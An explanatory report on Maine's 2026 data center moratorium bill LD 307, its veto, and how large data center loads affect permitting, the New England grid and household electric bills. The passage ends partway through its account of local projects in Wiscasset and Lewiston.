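# Maine's 2026 data center moratorium bill (LD 307), its veto and what followed

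## Data centers, electric load and who approves them in Maine

LD 307 was a bill in Maine's 132nd Legislature that would have stopped the state and its towns from approving data centers with an electric load of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. The Maine Senate gave the bill final passage on April 14, 2026, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026), and no other state legislature had passed a statewide pause of this kind. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24 because it contained no exemption for a data center planned at a closed paper mill in Jay. On April 29 the bill's supporters in the legislature fell short of the two-thirds vote they needed to override the veto.

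### What a data center is, and why new ones are larger

A data center is a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computers for processing, storing and sending data, with equipment to keep them cool. A March 2026 draft of LD 307, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, defined the term similarly, as any facility that mainly holds electronics for handling digital information and controls its indoor conditions for the equipment's sake. The facility could be inside a larger structure. Read literally, this definition includes a hospital's server room, so the draft had to use size to single out the projects that worried legislators.

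Data centers vary widely in how much power they need. Juliet Homer, an engineer at the federal Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, briefed the Maine Data Center Advisory Council, which Mills created after the veto. The council's *Environmental Considerations* (2026) gives her figures. A small data center that one organization runs for its own use needs 1 to 5 megawatts, and a large one of that type needs 20 to 60. Hyperscalers, which are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, typically need more than 100 megawatts at a site and several hundred at their big campuses. A later briefing from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, in the council's *Economic and Community Development* (2026), noted that the term "data center" covers both a 2-megawatt building and a 5,000-megawatt campus.

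AI has pushed new projects toward the upper end because AI systems need far more computing than ordinary business software, and their chips draw a lot of power in a small space. Homer quoted a trade-press figure of 50 to 120 kilowatts or more for a single AI rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers. At 100 kilowatts each, 200 racks draw 20 megawatts, not including cooling.

AI has also changed where developers look for land. A company that answers users' requests in real time wants its machines fairly close to those users. Training a large model doesn't require quick responses to users, so the company can choose a site that offers large amounts of power and land. Rural places far from big cities can therefore attract proposals they would not have seen when most data centers hosted websites and stored company records.

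### What 20 megawatts amounts to

Load is the electric power that a customer draws, and a megawatt is one million watts of it. A megawatt measures a rate, like the flow through a pipe. The quantity that passes over time is energy, in megawatt-hours: one megawatt drawn for one hour is one megawatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so a data center that drew 20 megawatts around the clock would use

20 × 8,760 = 175,200 megawatt-hours a year.

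Data centers run day and night, so the round-the-clock assumption is more realistic for them than for a sawmill or a school. It still gives an upper limit on electricity use, since few facilities draw their full rated load every hour.

Maine had 742,549 residential customers in 2024, and they used an average of 550 kilowatt-hours a month, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At that rate, a home uses 6.6 megawatt-hours a year, so the 20-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as about 26,500 Maine homes, or 3.6 percent of the state's residential customers. Homer's briefing gave a lower figure, around 15,000 homes, because she used a general conversion that implies over 950 kilowatt-hours a month per home. Maine homes use much less, probably in part because about half of them heat with oil.

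Retail electricity sales to Maine's homes and businesses together came to 11,341,591 megawatt-hours in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Maine Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). One data center at the threshold would add about 1.5 percent to that total.

| Constant load | Energy per year (MWh) | Equivalent Maine homes | Share of Maine's 2024 retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|
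| 5 MW | 43,800 | 6,600 | 0.4% |
| 20 MW | 175,200 | 26,500 | 1.5% |
| 100 MW | 876,000 | 133,000 | 7.7% |
| 500 MW | 4,380,000 | 664,000 | 39% |
| 1,000 MW | 8,760,000 | 1,330,000 | 77% |

A typical hyperscale site falls around the third row. The last two rows are also realistic. Homer told the council that utilities elsewhere in the country now receive single requests for 500 or 1,000 megawatts. The International Energy Agency says a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction will use 20 times as much, according to a guide to building data centers in Maine by Foley Hoag, a law firm that advises developers. Two million households is well over twice the number of homes on Maine's grid.

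Twenty megawatts is small for the AI industry but fairly large for Maine. New England's grid operator uses the same cutoff in its first forecast of large loads, published in 2026, which counts projects of 20 megawatts or more that have signed a formal study agreement (McBride, 2026, *Planning for Large Loads in New England*). The committee draft of LD 307 counted load across a whole site, including adjoining parcels under common ownership or control, so a developer could not have avoided the threshold by putting up three 15-megawatt buildings side by side.

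### What Maine had in early 2026

Maine had eight or nine data centers, by different counts. Penobscot Bay Pilot's *Maine treads lightly amid AI data center expansion* listed eight, all small, citing the industry database Data Center Map. A Bloomberg report of the veto, in Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, put the number at nine. Neither count can include every server room, because small facilities on a company's own premises are common in the state. It was undisputed, and mattered for the bill, that Maine had not yet experienced large-scale data center development. Meeting notes from the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) still recorded this in July 2026.

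Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gave the council some reasons at that July meeting. Power costs more in New England than in the regions where the industry has clustered, Maine is far from large populations and fiber-optic routes, and permits and grid connections are slow. In its favor, the state has a cold climate, relatively cheap land and plenty of water. Foley Hoag is more optimistic about fiber and price, citing an existing 1,100-mile fiber network that any carrier may use and commercial and industrial power prices that are low to moderate for the Northeast. But Maine's average retail price in 2024 was 19.66 cents per kilowatt-hour, the eighth highest in the country.

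### Who has to say yes

A data center developer in Maine needs separate approvals from the town, the state's environmental regulator and sometimes its utility regulator, as well as an agreement with the electric utility. No single agency licenses data centers. Some of these steps can happen at the same time, while others depend on earlier ones.

The town decides whether a data center can be built on a given piece of land. Maine is a home-rule state, so municipalities govern their own local affairs, including zoning and local permits. A town can require a conditional-use permit, which puts each project through its own public review. It can also negotiate a host community agreement, a binding contract in which the developer promises money or limits on its operations. The developer also needs the ordinary permits for building, fire safety, wiring, water and sewer. Where there is no municipal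 government, the state's Land Use Planning Commission takes the town's place. A local refusal can be enough to end a project, as when the Lewiston City Council voted down a 24-megawatt proposal in December 2025.

The Maine Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) decides whether a data center's construction and operation meet state standards for land, water, air and noise. The permits required depend on the project's physical features. A development that disturbs more than 20 acres, or creates more than 3 acres of roofs, pavement and other hard surface, needs a permit under the Site Location of Development Act. That review covers stormwater, groundwater, wildlife, noise and light. A single-story hall of 100,000 square feet, typical for a hyperscale building, covers 2.3 acres, so parking and roads could easily bring the total above 3 acres. Work in or beside wetlands, streams and other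 protected places needs a separate permit. Backup generators may need an air license. Discharging cooling water into a river requires a wastewater license, which the DEP takes 210 to 270 days to review, including 30 days for public comment.

A data center's water use depends heavily on how it is cooled. Homer's briefing to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council put consumption at 500,000 to 6 million gallons a year per megawatt of computing capacity, with air-cooled designs at the low end and evaporative cooling at the high end. For 20 megawatts of computing, that is roughly 27,000 to 330,000 gallons a day. Maine requires a permit for a well that draws 50,000 gallons in a day or 75,000 in a week if it lies within 500 feet of a wetland, a stream or a neighbor's supply well. Farther away, the thresholds are 144,000 and 216,000 gallons. An evaporatively cooled data center of this size would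 need the permit wherever its well was, while an air-cooled one, drawing about 190,000 gallons a week if its use were steady all year, would need it only near those features.

None of the DEP's triggers is based on electric load. A developer who moves into an existing mill building may clear little land and add little pavement, so the project could stay below the acreage thresholds while using as much electricity as a small city.

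The utility handles a data center's electric service. Central Maine Power serves 82 percent of the state's residential market and Versant Power 15 percent, according to Insight Engine (2026). Large users usually connect straight to the high-voltage transmission lines instead of the local wires that feed homes. McBride describes three phases in the connection process. The developer first approaches the utility to discuss in general terms whether the project is feasible. Next, the developer formally applies for service, with an agreement to study how the new load would affect the system. In the last phase, the developer commits to construction, signs the contracts and makes the required payments. The utility's engineers work out what equipment the load needs, but it is not their job to judge whether the town wants a data center.

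The Maine Public Utilities Commission (PUC), which regulates electric utilities and approves their rates, has a less direct role. Its chair, Philip Bartlett, told the advisory council in July 2026 that the PUC has jurisdiction over data centers because they are large utility customers. The PUC sets the terms of utility service and designs the rates that divide costs among customers. It reviews certain transmission upgrades needed for large loads, and it can require a certificate of public convenience and necessity, a formal finding that the public needs a utility project. It also oversees regulated gas and water utilities, which matters if a data center burns gas on site or uses a lot of water. But a project that existing power lines and rates can accommodate may never come before the PUC as a separate case.

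Even state officials did not have all the information about utility service for large data centers in one place. In a letter of May 20, 2026, three weeks after the vote on the veto, the Maine Department of Energy Resources (2026) encouraged the PUC to open a proceeding to find out how a large data center would obtain electric or gas service, what deposits and timelines would apply, and how many had applied for service or asked about it.

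### Why the bill was a moratorium and not a ban

A moratorium temporarily halts the accepting or granting of applications, while a ban forbids the activity itself until someone repeals it. Many news reports used the words interchangeably, and Governing's headline called LD 307 a ban. The committee draft, however, would have repealed the suspension on November 1, 2027, and the version that reached Mills also ran only to November 2027. Permitting would then have resumed unless legislators voted to extend the halt. For a developer with investors waiting, though, a pause of a year and a half might end a project as surely as a ban would. The halt would have barred towns and agencies from approving data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but smaller ones could still have applied.

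### The regional grid

Maine's approvals do not cover the wider power system. ISO New England, a nonprofit, runs the grid and the wholesale electricity markets of the six New England states. *Planning for Large Loads in New England* (Winne, 2026) divides ISO New England's work into directing the flow of power over high-voltage lines, administering the markets where generators sell electricity, and planning ten years ahead. ISO New England does not own power lines, sell electricity to households or control where anyone builds. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates both ISO New England and the transmission system. Part of northern Maine is instead on a separate grid that connects to New Brunswick, Canada.

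The Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Energy Profile* (2026) shows that Maine uses roughly 10 percent of New England's electricity. A 20-megawatt data center that adds 1.5 percent to the state's consumption therefore adds only about 0.15 percent to the region's. In its 2026 forecast, ISO New England counted only two large data center or cryptocurrency projects in formal study across all six states. Their combined load would be up to 285 megawatts when complete, and ISO New England expected them to add about 110 megawatts to the region's peak demand by the 2030s. Maine's legislature could pause construction only within Maine, but a data center in Massachusetts or Connecticut would buy its power in the same wholesale market that supplies most Maine homes.

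## How a large data center can change other customers' electric bills

The main worry behind LD 307 was that Maine households would pay for data centers. A large data center could raise the regional price of power. Utilities might have to build lines and substations for it that all customers help pay for, and if it closed early, other customers could be left paying for equipment nobody needs. When Governor Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council in April 2026, she told state agencies to protect everyone who pays an electric bill from each of these costs, according to the council's website. A large data center could also lower other customers' bills by paying part of the cost of the existing grid.

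### What Maine households already pay for

The Maine Office of the Public Advocate's *Behind the Bill* (2026) breaks down the monthly bill of a Central Maine Power (CMP) household that uses 550 kilowatt-hours. The office represents utility customers before regulators.

| Part of the bill | October 2020 | October 2026 | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply (generating the power) | $40 | $70 | Natural gas prices |
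| Distribution (local poles and wires) | $28 | $47 | Storm repairs |
| Transmission (high-voltage lines) | $20 | $29 | Replacement of old lines, high federally set profits |
| Stranded costs | $0.35 | $9 | Community solar program |
| Efficiency and low-income programs | $2.70 | $2.30 | Lower efficiency charge |
| Total | $91 | $157 | |

General inflation would account for about $27 of the $66 increase. The "stranded costs" on a Maine bill come mostly from past state energy programs and are unrelated to stranded assets, the abandoned equipment people worry about with data centers.

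The office does not list data centers among the causes, and Maine had no large ones that could have raised bills. Natural gas had a much bigger effect. Consultants at the Brattle Group found that the supply price in Maine rose from 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to 17 cents in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce worldwide. Their study, the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Factors Driving Electricity Prices in Maine* (2026), also cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that gas prices moved Maine's electricity price by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in either direction between 2019 and 2024. For a home using 550 kilowatt-hours a month, 5 cents changes the monthly bill by $27.50. If a data center added a dollar or two, the increase would be hard to detect among swings that large.

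Bills are still rising. About 90 percent of Maine's residential customers buy their power through the standard offer, a default supply rate that the PUC sets each year through competitive bids. The 2026 rates added about $11 a month for CMP customers and most Versant Power customers, and $16 in Versant's far northern district (Connecticut Public, 2025). On November 17, 2026, the PUC accepted bids that will add about another $5 a month for CMP customers in January and roughly $2.30 for those in Versant's Aroostook district (WGAN, *Standard offer rates to increase for Maine power customers in 2027*, 2026). It was to take bids for Versant's larger Bangor Hydro district the next day (Andrews, *State approves higher standard offer rates for CMP and Versant’s Aroostook district*, 2026). The PUC again attributed the increases to natural gas prices, this time citing the conflicts in Iran and Ukraine.

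Transmission charges might fall in 2027. Federal regulators ordered New England's utilities to retroactively lower their profits on high-voltage lines, which would return $130 million to Maine customers. The utilities have appealed, Erdenesanaa (2026) reported in *$130M refund to Maine customers in limbo as electric utilities appeal order*.

### Regional supply prices

ISO New England calls on power plants in order of cost, starting with the lowest. Wind, solar and nuclear plants run first because their fuel costs little or nothing, followed by gas plants and, when supply is tightest, oil plants. The last plant needed sets the price that every running plant receives. In the Brattle consultants' illustration, the last plant needed to meet demand of 20,000 megawatts costs $45 per megawatt-hour to run, so a wind farm with no fuel costs also earns $45 per megawatt-hour.

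A new data center adds demand, so the region has to use the next plant in order of cost. If that plant costs about the same to run as the last one, the price hardly changes. If it burns oil, the price can jump for everybody. In New England, the last plant needed nearly always depends on gas. Gas plants directly set the price for 81 percent of load in 2023, and pumped storage, which usually fills its reservoirs using gas-priced power, set it for another 17 percent. During cold spells, the gas pipelines into the region can fill up, and then expensive liquefied natural gas sets the price. Because a data center keeps running through cold spells, its effect on the price in those few days could matter more than its effect over the rest of the year.

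Supply rates also include capacity payments, which keep enough power plants available to meet the highest demand the grid operator expects. Higher expected demand means buying more capacity, usually at a higher price per megawatt.

Celina Cunningham, who heads the state energy department, told the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on July 9, 2026, that large new loads without new supply can raise the price of energy and of capacity, and that everyone who buys in those markets shares the added cost. The increase would reach standard offer customers after a delay, because suppliers base their bids on what they expect power to cost in the coming year.

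If new demand raised the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour and suppliers passed all of it on, a home using 550 kilowatt-hours a month would pay 55 cents more each month. At 2024 sales levels, Maine customers together would pay about $11 million more a year, and all New England customers roughly $117 million more. The data center would pay the higher price for its own electricity but would not be charged for the increase in other customers' bills.

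Moving the price even that far in an ordinary hour would take a lot of load. Gross summer peak demand in New England is about 27,000 megawatts, according to New Project Media's *ISO-NE debut large-load forecast shows dearth of data center projects*. A 20-megawatt data center, the smallest that LD 307 would have stopped, would add less than 0.1 percent to that, and a 500-megawatt campus would add nearly 2 percent.

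#### How much new load New England expects

The two large projects in ISO New England's forecast are both outside Maine. One is a 200-megawatt data center in northeastern Massachusetts, and the other is 85 megawatts of "general electrification" in Connecticut (Rojo, 2026, *Final Draft 2026 Large Load Forecast*).

The forecasters discount what developers ask for, since many projects shrink or die. A project that has signed a study agreement counts at 60 percent of its requested size, and one with a construction agreement at 80 percent. Data centers take a further cut to 70 percent because they seldom use all the power they request. By these general factors, a data center asking for 200 megawatts at the study stage counts as

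200 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 84 megawatts.

Forecasters can discount further if the developer keeps changing the plans or the grid needs major upgrades.

The two projects would use about 800 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2030s, according to ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026). ISO New England expects the region's annual consumption to grow from 116,679 gigawatt-hours in 2026 to 127,660 in 2035, Utility Dive reported. The two projects therefore account for about 7 percent of the expected growth, and most of the rest comes from heat pumps and electric vehicles. ISO New England's forecast of growth over roughly a decade has fallen from 17 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2025 and 9 percent now.

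Growth in winter demand matters for reliability because gas runs short in winter. Winter peaks are rising and could rival summer peaks by 2035, according to VermontBiz's *Regional electricity demand to increase 9% over the next decade*. At the July 9 meeting, Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that data centers that train AI models can change their power use suddenly, which makes the grid harder to keep stable. Mid-sized centers with a mixture of tasks may not cause this problem.

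The forecast could miss smaller or earlier-stage projects, but as of mid-2026 it offered little evidence that data centers inside New England would soon raise Maine's supply rates.

#### Data centers elsewhere, and what could protect Maine

Data centers outside New England could still raise Maine's bills by pushing up the price of gas, and a pause on construction in Maine could not prevent that. The Brattle consultants cite a forecast that data centers nationwide will need 176 gigawatts by 2035, five times what they use now and equal to about 23 percent of current national peak demand. Much of that power would come from gas plants, which compete with New England's for fuel. The consultants expect rising gas exports to affect gas prices more in the short run, but data centers could have a very large effect later if they keep growing.

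The usual proposal for protecting other customers from higher supply prices is to have a data center bring its own generation. If it adds as much supply as demand, at the same hours, the regional price need not rise. But one council member said that a new power plant can take about five years to build, while a developer may want to open a data center in 18 months. Until the plant was running, other customers would be buying power in a tighter market. Another member worried that data centers with their own gas plants would worsen the region's gas problem.

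A data center could also cut its use when power is most expensive. Hoffman told the council that even modest reductions at peak times can help the whole system. But the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes data centers as relatively insensitive to price. High prices alone might not lead one to cut back, so a contract would probably have to require it.

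### New lines and substations

Transmission and distribution (T&D) costs cover the high-voltage lines and local wires that carry power. They rise when a new customer needs new equipment. The most obvious example is the substation and short stretch of line that serve the data center itself. It is usually clear who caused these costs, and a utility can charge that customer directly.

The costs of grid upgrades farther from the data center are harder to assign. A large load in one town may overload a line 50 miles away, and the upgrade may also help other customers or replace equipment that was already wearing out. Regulators then have to decide how much of the cost is due to the data center. Dividing grid costs among customers is called cost allocation.

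Under current rules, customers in all six New England states share the cost of the regional transmission network. Maine uses one-tenth of the region's electricity. If its customers paid the same share of the cost, a $100 million regional upgrade for a data center would cost them about $10 million, wherever the data center was. Local transmission costs can differ by utility. The PUC regulates distribution rates and federal regulators set transmission rates, so no single Maine agency controls the whole delivery charge.

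A dispute in Maryland shows how large these shared costs can become. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia. It allocated $2 billion of the capital cost of new regional lines to Maryland customers, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs*. The office, which represents residential customers, puts the bill at $1.6 billion over the first ten years and supports a pending federal complaint about it. Because the lines were planned around forecasts of data center growth, customers can owe money for them before anyone knows whether the data centers will open.

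New England also spreads the cost of regional lines across state borders, so the same thing could happen there, though the amounts would be much smaller under the current forecast, which includes one data center. The rules may also change. In June 2026, federal regulators opened a proceeding on how ISO New England connects large loads and who pays the costs. They also asked the grid operator to report on whether the region will have enough power plants to serve those loads.

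Maine can reduce these costs by steering data centers toward places where the grid has spare capacity. Cunningham told the council that industrial electricity sales have fallen significantly, which has left underused grid equipment at old industrial sites. A project at such a site might need little new construction, while the same project on a weak part of the grid could need a great deal.

### How a new customer can lower everyone's rates

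Most of the cost of a grid is fixed, because a utility has to pay for its lines and substations however much electricity flows through them. If a new customer buys a lot of power and needs little new equipment, the utility can spread those fixed costs over more sales, and everyone's rate goes down.

Suppose a utility must recover fixed costs *F* each year from sales of *S*. Its average rate is *F/S*. A data center then adds sales *s*, and the equipment it needs adds a yearly cost *E*. The new rate is

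(*F* + *E*) / (*S* + *s*).

This is lower than the old rate whenever

*E/s* < *F/S*.

Other customers gain if the new equipment costs less per unit of new sales than the existing grid costs per unit of existing sales. They break even when *E* = *F* × *s/S*.

Take a grid that costs $600 million a year and delivers 12 million megawatt-hours. These are invented figures, but the sales are close to Maine's, and the resulting rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour is close to CMP's transmission charge of 5.3 cents. A data center that draws 100 megawatts around the clock adds 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. The break-even cost of new equipment is then 600 × 0.876/12 = $43.8 million a year. (This is a yearly cost that includes the utility's profit. The purchase price would be several times higher.)

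| Yearly cost of new equipment | New rate (cents per kWh) | Monthly charge for a 550-kWh home | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 5.00 | $27.50 | |
| $10 million | 4.74 | $26.06 | −$1.44 |
| $43.8 million | 5.00 | $27.50 | none |
| $80 million | 5.28 | $29.05 | +$1.55 |

The example assumes that the data center pays the same rate per kilowatt-hour as other customers, which it probably wouldn't. Large users that connect directly to transmission lines have a reasonable argument against paying for neighborhood poles and wires. Other customers benefit only if the data center pays more toward the grid than it adds to the grid's costs. If it paid only 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would contribute $17.5 million a year, and other customers would lose money if the new equipment cost more than that each year. A discount meant to attract a data center could therefore turn a gain for other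 customers into a loss. A data center that paid nothing toward distribution also wouldn't help cover storm repairs, the biggest reason distribution charges have gone up.

In the favorable case above, the home saves 0.26 cents per kilowatt-hour on delivery, but a higher supply rate could cancel that saving. The supply rate for CMP customers is now 12.7 cents, so an increase of about 2 percent would be enough.

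The balance for Maine also depends on where the data center is. A data center in Maine would help pay for the state's local grid, while buyers across New England would absorb most of any increase in supply prices. One in Massachusetts would raise Maine's supply prices by about as much and pay nothing toward Maine's local grid, although it would pay a share of regional transmission costs. On these factors alone, Maine could benefit from hosting a data center that New England was going to get anyway, provided that connecting it to the grid cost little and it paid a fairly high rate.

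### Equipment left without a customer

The savings in the example depend on the data center arriving and staying. If the utility builds the equipment and the data center never comes, the cost *E* remains without the new sales *s* to help cover it. This is called the stranded-asset problem, and it can make a project that would have lowered rates raise them instead. Each home would pay 46 cents a month more than if nobody had proposed the project if the equipment costs $10 million a year, and $3.67 more if it costs $80 million a year.

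Residential customers could end up with the bill if a data center never develops, uses less power than expected or leaves before paying its full share, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Proposed data center consumer protection regulations need tightening, OPC tells state regulators*. Maryland's regulators have drafted rules for all three cases. ISO New England counts early-stage data centers at less than half their requested size, which suggests that projects fall short often enough to plan for.

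Utilities recover the cost of equipment over decades. A council member said that large data center developers often plan over about 15 years, roughly the period over which they write off a building. If a utility spread the cost of a substation evenly over 40 years and the data center closed after 15, more than 60 percent of the cost would still be unrecovered. Unless another large customer took over the site, regulators would have to divide the loss between the utility's shareholders and its other customers.

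### Cost allocation and large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very large electricity users, such as data centers. These tariffs often require a customer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less than planned, stay for a fixed number of years, post money or a guarantee in advance, and pay a fee if it leaves early. The utility can draw on the money or guarantee if the customer goes bankrupt and can't pay what it owes.

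Brattle's *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025) shows that utilities have set terms for large loads in different ways. Portland General Electric in Oregon used an existing rate for large customers. Ameren Missouri proposed adding requirements to its existing rate for loads of 100 megawatts or more. Duke Energy Indiana signed a special agreement with Meta. These tariffs vary enough that the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center helps maintain a national database of them, which Lindemann describes in *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa) & Trends Across the U.S* (2026).

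Oregon went further and gave data centers their own rate class. According to Jenks's *Energy Affordability & Good Grid Neighbor Capacity* (2026), regulators there assign costs directly to that class where they can, then allocate other costs of growth. A separate class makes it easier to see whether data centers as a group cover their own costs, since those costs are no longer averaged with those of other industrial customers.

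A tariff's details determine how much it protects other customers. In Wisconsin, a utility proposed a tariff for customers of 500 megawatts or more, and critics said it would leave all ratepayers paying a quarter of the data centers' infrastructure costs, as Wisconsin Examiner (2026) reported. Regulators approved the rate in April 2026 with stricter financial safeguards. By late June, Oracle, a major customer of a planned $15 billion campus, had sued the regulators over the requirements, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026).

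A tariff copied from one of these states might not apply to most of the projects Maine is likely to get. A 24-megawatt data center like the one Lewiston rejected would fall below both the Missouri and the Wisconsin thresholds. Philip Bartlett, then chair of the PUC, told the advisory council that special rate contracts might suit Maine because projects vary so much. A contract can reflect grid conditions at a particular site, which a general tariff usually can't. Contracts also make it easier to give a customer a discount quietly, and one member of the public asked the council to ensure that they would not amount to "cutting a deal."

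The council discussed these costs under the principle of "cost-causer-pays," which means charging a data center for what it costs other customers. This is fairly easy to do for a substation and harder for a regional line. It is hardest for supply prices, because the PUC does not run the wholesale market and nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center. Jenks describes Oregon's new rate class as mainly addressing fixed costs. A good tariff could therefore protect other customers from stranded-asset costs and most wires costs but still leave them exposed to higher supply prices.

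### What prices in other states show

The most worrying evidence on supply prices comes from PJM, where the auction price of capacity rose from $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, according to December 2025 slides published by IPPSR, a public policy institute at Michigan State University. A home that draws 1.5 kilowatts when the system peaks would pay about $148 a year instead of $16, or $11 more a month, if its supplier passed on the full cost.

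Data centers did not cause all of the increase. The slides list growing data center load together with changes in how PJM rates gas plants in summer, a new method of crediting power plants for their reliability, and the price cap in the auction. These changes reduced the supply PJM counted or altered the auction while demand was rising. The slides also show that retail prices rose between July 2024 and July 2025 in PJM states and in some places outside PJM, and they treat capacity as one of several contributors. Comparing prices before and after can't separate these causes.

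Some utilities in PJM own power plants and can supply themselves, which protects their customers from a spike in auction prices. Maine relies on the regional wholesale markets for its generation, so its customers lack that protection, as do those in the more exposed parts of PJM. But developers have asked for several gigawatts in the Mid-Atlantic, while New England's forecast includes only one data center, of 200 megawatts. New Project Media suggests that high power costs, slow permitting and limited room on the transmission system have kept developers away. PJM's experience is therefore a reasonable guide to how a shortage would affect Maine customers, though it is less useful for judging how likely a shortage is.

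Higher electricity demand may also lower retail prices in the right conditions, according to a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle cited in Efficiency Maine's *ME Energy Landscape for 2026*. This is consistent with the break-even example for a grid with spare capacity. But the finding is about states' retail prices, and a state's average price can fall while households pay more if large users get most of the benefit.

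Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said there was "no correlation" between data center growth and higher electricity prices in a state and cited Maine as support, according to Penobscot Bay Pilot, which called the claim false. Maine does have high prices and few data centers, but that shows only that other things can make power expensive. Developers look for cheap power, so even if every data center raised prices somewhat, the states with the most of them could still have lower prices than Maine.

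The favorable finding probably applies best to Maine's old industrial sites, where the wires already exist and few customers use them. It applies less well to winter electricity supply. *Maine Could Ban New Data Centers*, by Beveridge & Diamond, a law firm that advises energy developers, notes that electric and gas transmission capacity are both limited in Maine and much of the Northeast. A closed mill may have a substation with spare capacity, but a data center there would still need power on the coldest January nights, when New England has the least gas available to generate it.

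## The projects and local opposition that led to the bill

Maine had no large data center when its legislature took up LD 307, but developers had been looking for sites for several years. They had explored at least six places besides the paper mill in Jay.

| Place | Developer | Electric load | Site | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millinocket | Nautilus Data Technologies | 60 MW | Closed paper mill | Abandoned in 2024 |
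| Wiscasset | Boundless Power | About 850 MW | Town land by a former nuclear plant | Town halted talks in November 2025 |
| Lewiston | MillCompute | 24 MW at first | Empty downtown mill | City council rejected it in December 2025 |
| Limestone | LiquidCool Solutions | 2 MW, then up to 26 MW | Warehouse at the former Loring Air Force Base | Seeking financing |
| Sanford | Northern New England Energy Company | 300 MW, generated on site | More than 1,000 acres near the Mousam River | Seeking a data center company |
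| Houlton area | Not named | 50 to 200 MW | Not disclosed | Abandoned |

### Millinocket

The first project stopped because of limited power, not local opposition. In 2021, Nautilus announced a $300 million data center with up to 30 jobs at the former Great Northern Paper mill. The site could not supply enough power for the AI customer Nautilus wanted, and the company stopped work in 2024, Bangor Daily News (2025) reported.

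The people redeveloping the mill then asked the state to limit data centers there. Power generated at the site can go to tenants without passing through a public utility, and the redevelopers feared that one data center would buy all of it. Flynn (2025), in *Testimony to Joint Legislative Committee EUT*, argued on their behalf that data center companies came to the area only for its cheap hydropower. A planned salmon farm and a biofuel plant, which would together employ 130 people, also needed affordable power.

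The resulting law, LD 912, took effect in May 2025. To stay exempt from utility regulation, a company that generates power for tenants at such a site can use no more than 25 percent of its capacity for data centers, according to the Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2025). Colan (2025) explained in *Testimony Before the Energy, Utilities and Technology Committee* that the governor's energy office took no side but was reluctant to set a statewide precedent while best practices were still emerging.

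### Wiscasset

Wiscasset, a coastal town of about 4,000 people, owns 300 acres beside the former Maine Yankee nuclear plant. The plant's remaining substation and high-voltage lines made the land attractive to Fred Robinson, a developer who first wrote to the town in November 2024. Residents learned of a possible $5 billion data center only in September 2025. By then the town manager had signed a nondisclosure agreement that barred the town from naming the developer or sharing technical details.

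Wiscasset had already lost a housing grant over the talks. Lincoln County had awarded the town $240,000 in federal pandemic money to study building 110 homes on the same land. In February 2025, the town's economic development director, Aaron Chrostowsky, told a regional planner that he would use the money to study a data center instead, and the county withdrew the grant that May. The Daily Yonder's *How a data center derailed $240,000 for affordable housing in rural Maine* (2026) reconstructed these events from public records. Chrostowsky said the town had explained its dilemma to the county, which was that the data center offered a chance to greatly enlarge the tax base.

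At a selectboard meeting in October 2025, residents spoke about property values and the loss of rural land, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Comments continue over potential data center*. One worried that higher electric bills could cancel out any gain in taxes. The board halted the discussions on November 4.

Residents were worried about their electricity bills, but the NDA kept them from knowing how big the project was. It expired in August 2026, and the papers that the town then released put the data center's use at around 7,500 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Boothbay Register's *Unredacted NDA names Wiscasset’s data center inquirer* (2026). That is an average load of about 850 megawatts, and two-thirds as much electricity as all of Maine's homes and businesses bought in 2024. Robinson had told the town that the data center would pay for any transmission upgrades. The town's lawyer,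 Todd Griset of Preti Flaherty, doubted that the existing lines could carry the load and warned that the new supply it required might cost ratepayers or taxpayers money.

### Lewiston

MillCompute wanted to put a $300 million AI data center in Bates Mill No. 3, in downtown Lewiston. The first phase was to be 24 megawatts. Lewiston City Council's *Order, Approving the Joint Development Agreement with MillCompute LLC* (2025) would have given the company exclusive rights for 20 years to develop up to 125 megawatts in city-controlled buildings on the mill campus. A possible second phase included a gas-fired power plant in the old boiler house.

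City staff had a reasonable case for the project. The mill had been empty since TD Bank left during the pandemic. The owner had found very little commercial demand for it, and its floors were too wide to get enough daylight for housing. Central Maine Power reported that the nearby grid had spare capacity.

The real estate would have owed about $3.3 million a year in property tax, and the city would have returned 90 percent of it to the developer for the first ten years. Lewiston would have kept $333,000 a year and received another $465,000 from the state, which covers half of what cities lose through a tax exemption for business equipment. Staff described this as a split of 79 percent to the developer and 21 percent to the city. That split leaves out the tax on the exempt equipment, about $930,000 a year, which MillCompute also would not have paid. The returned property taxes alone would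 have come to $100,000 a year for each of the 30 jobs the city expected.

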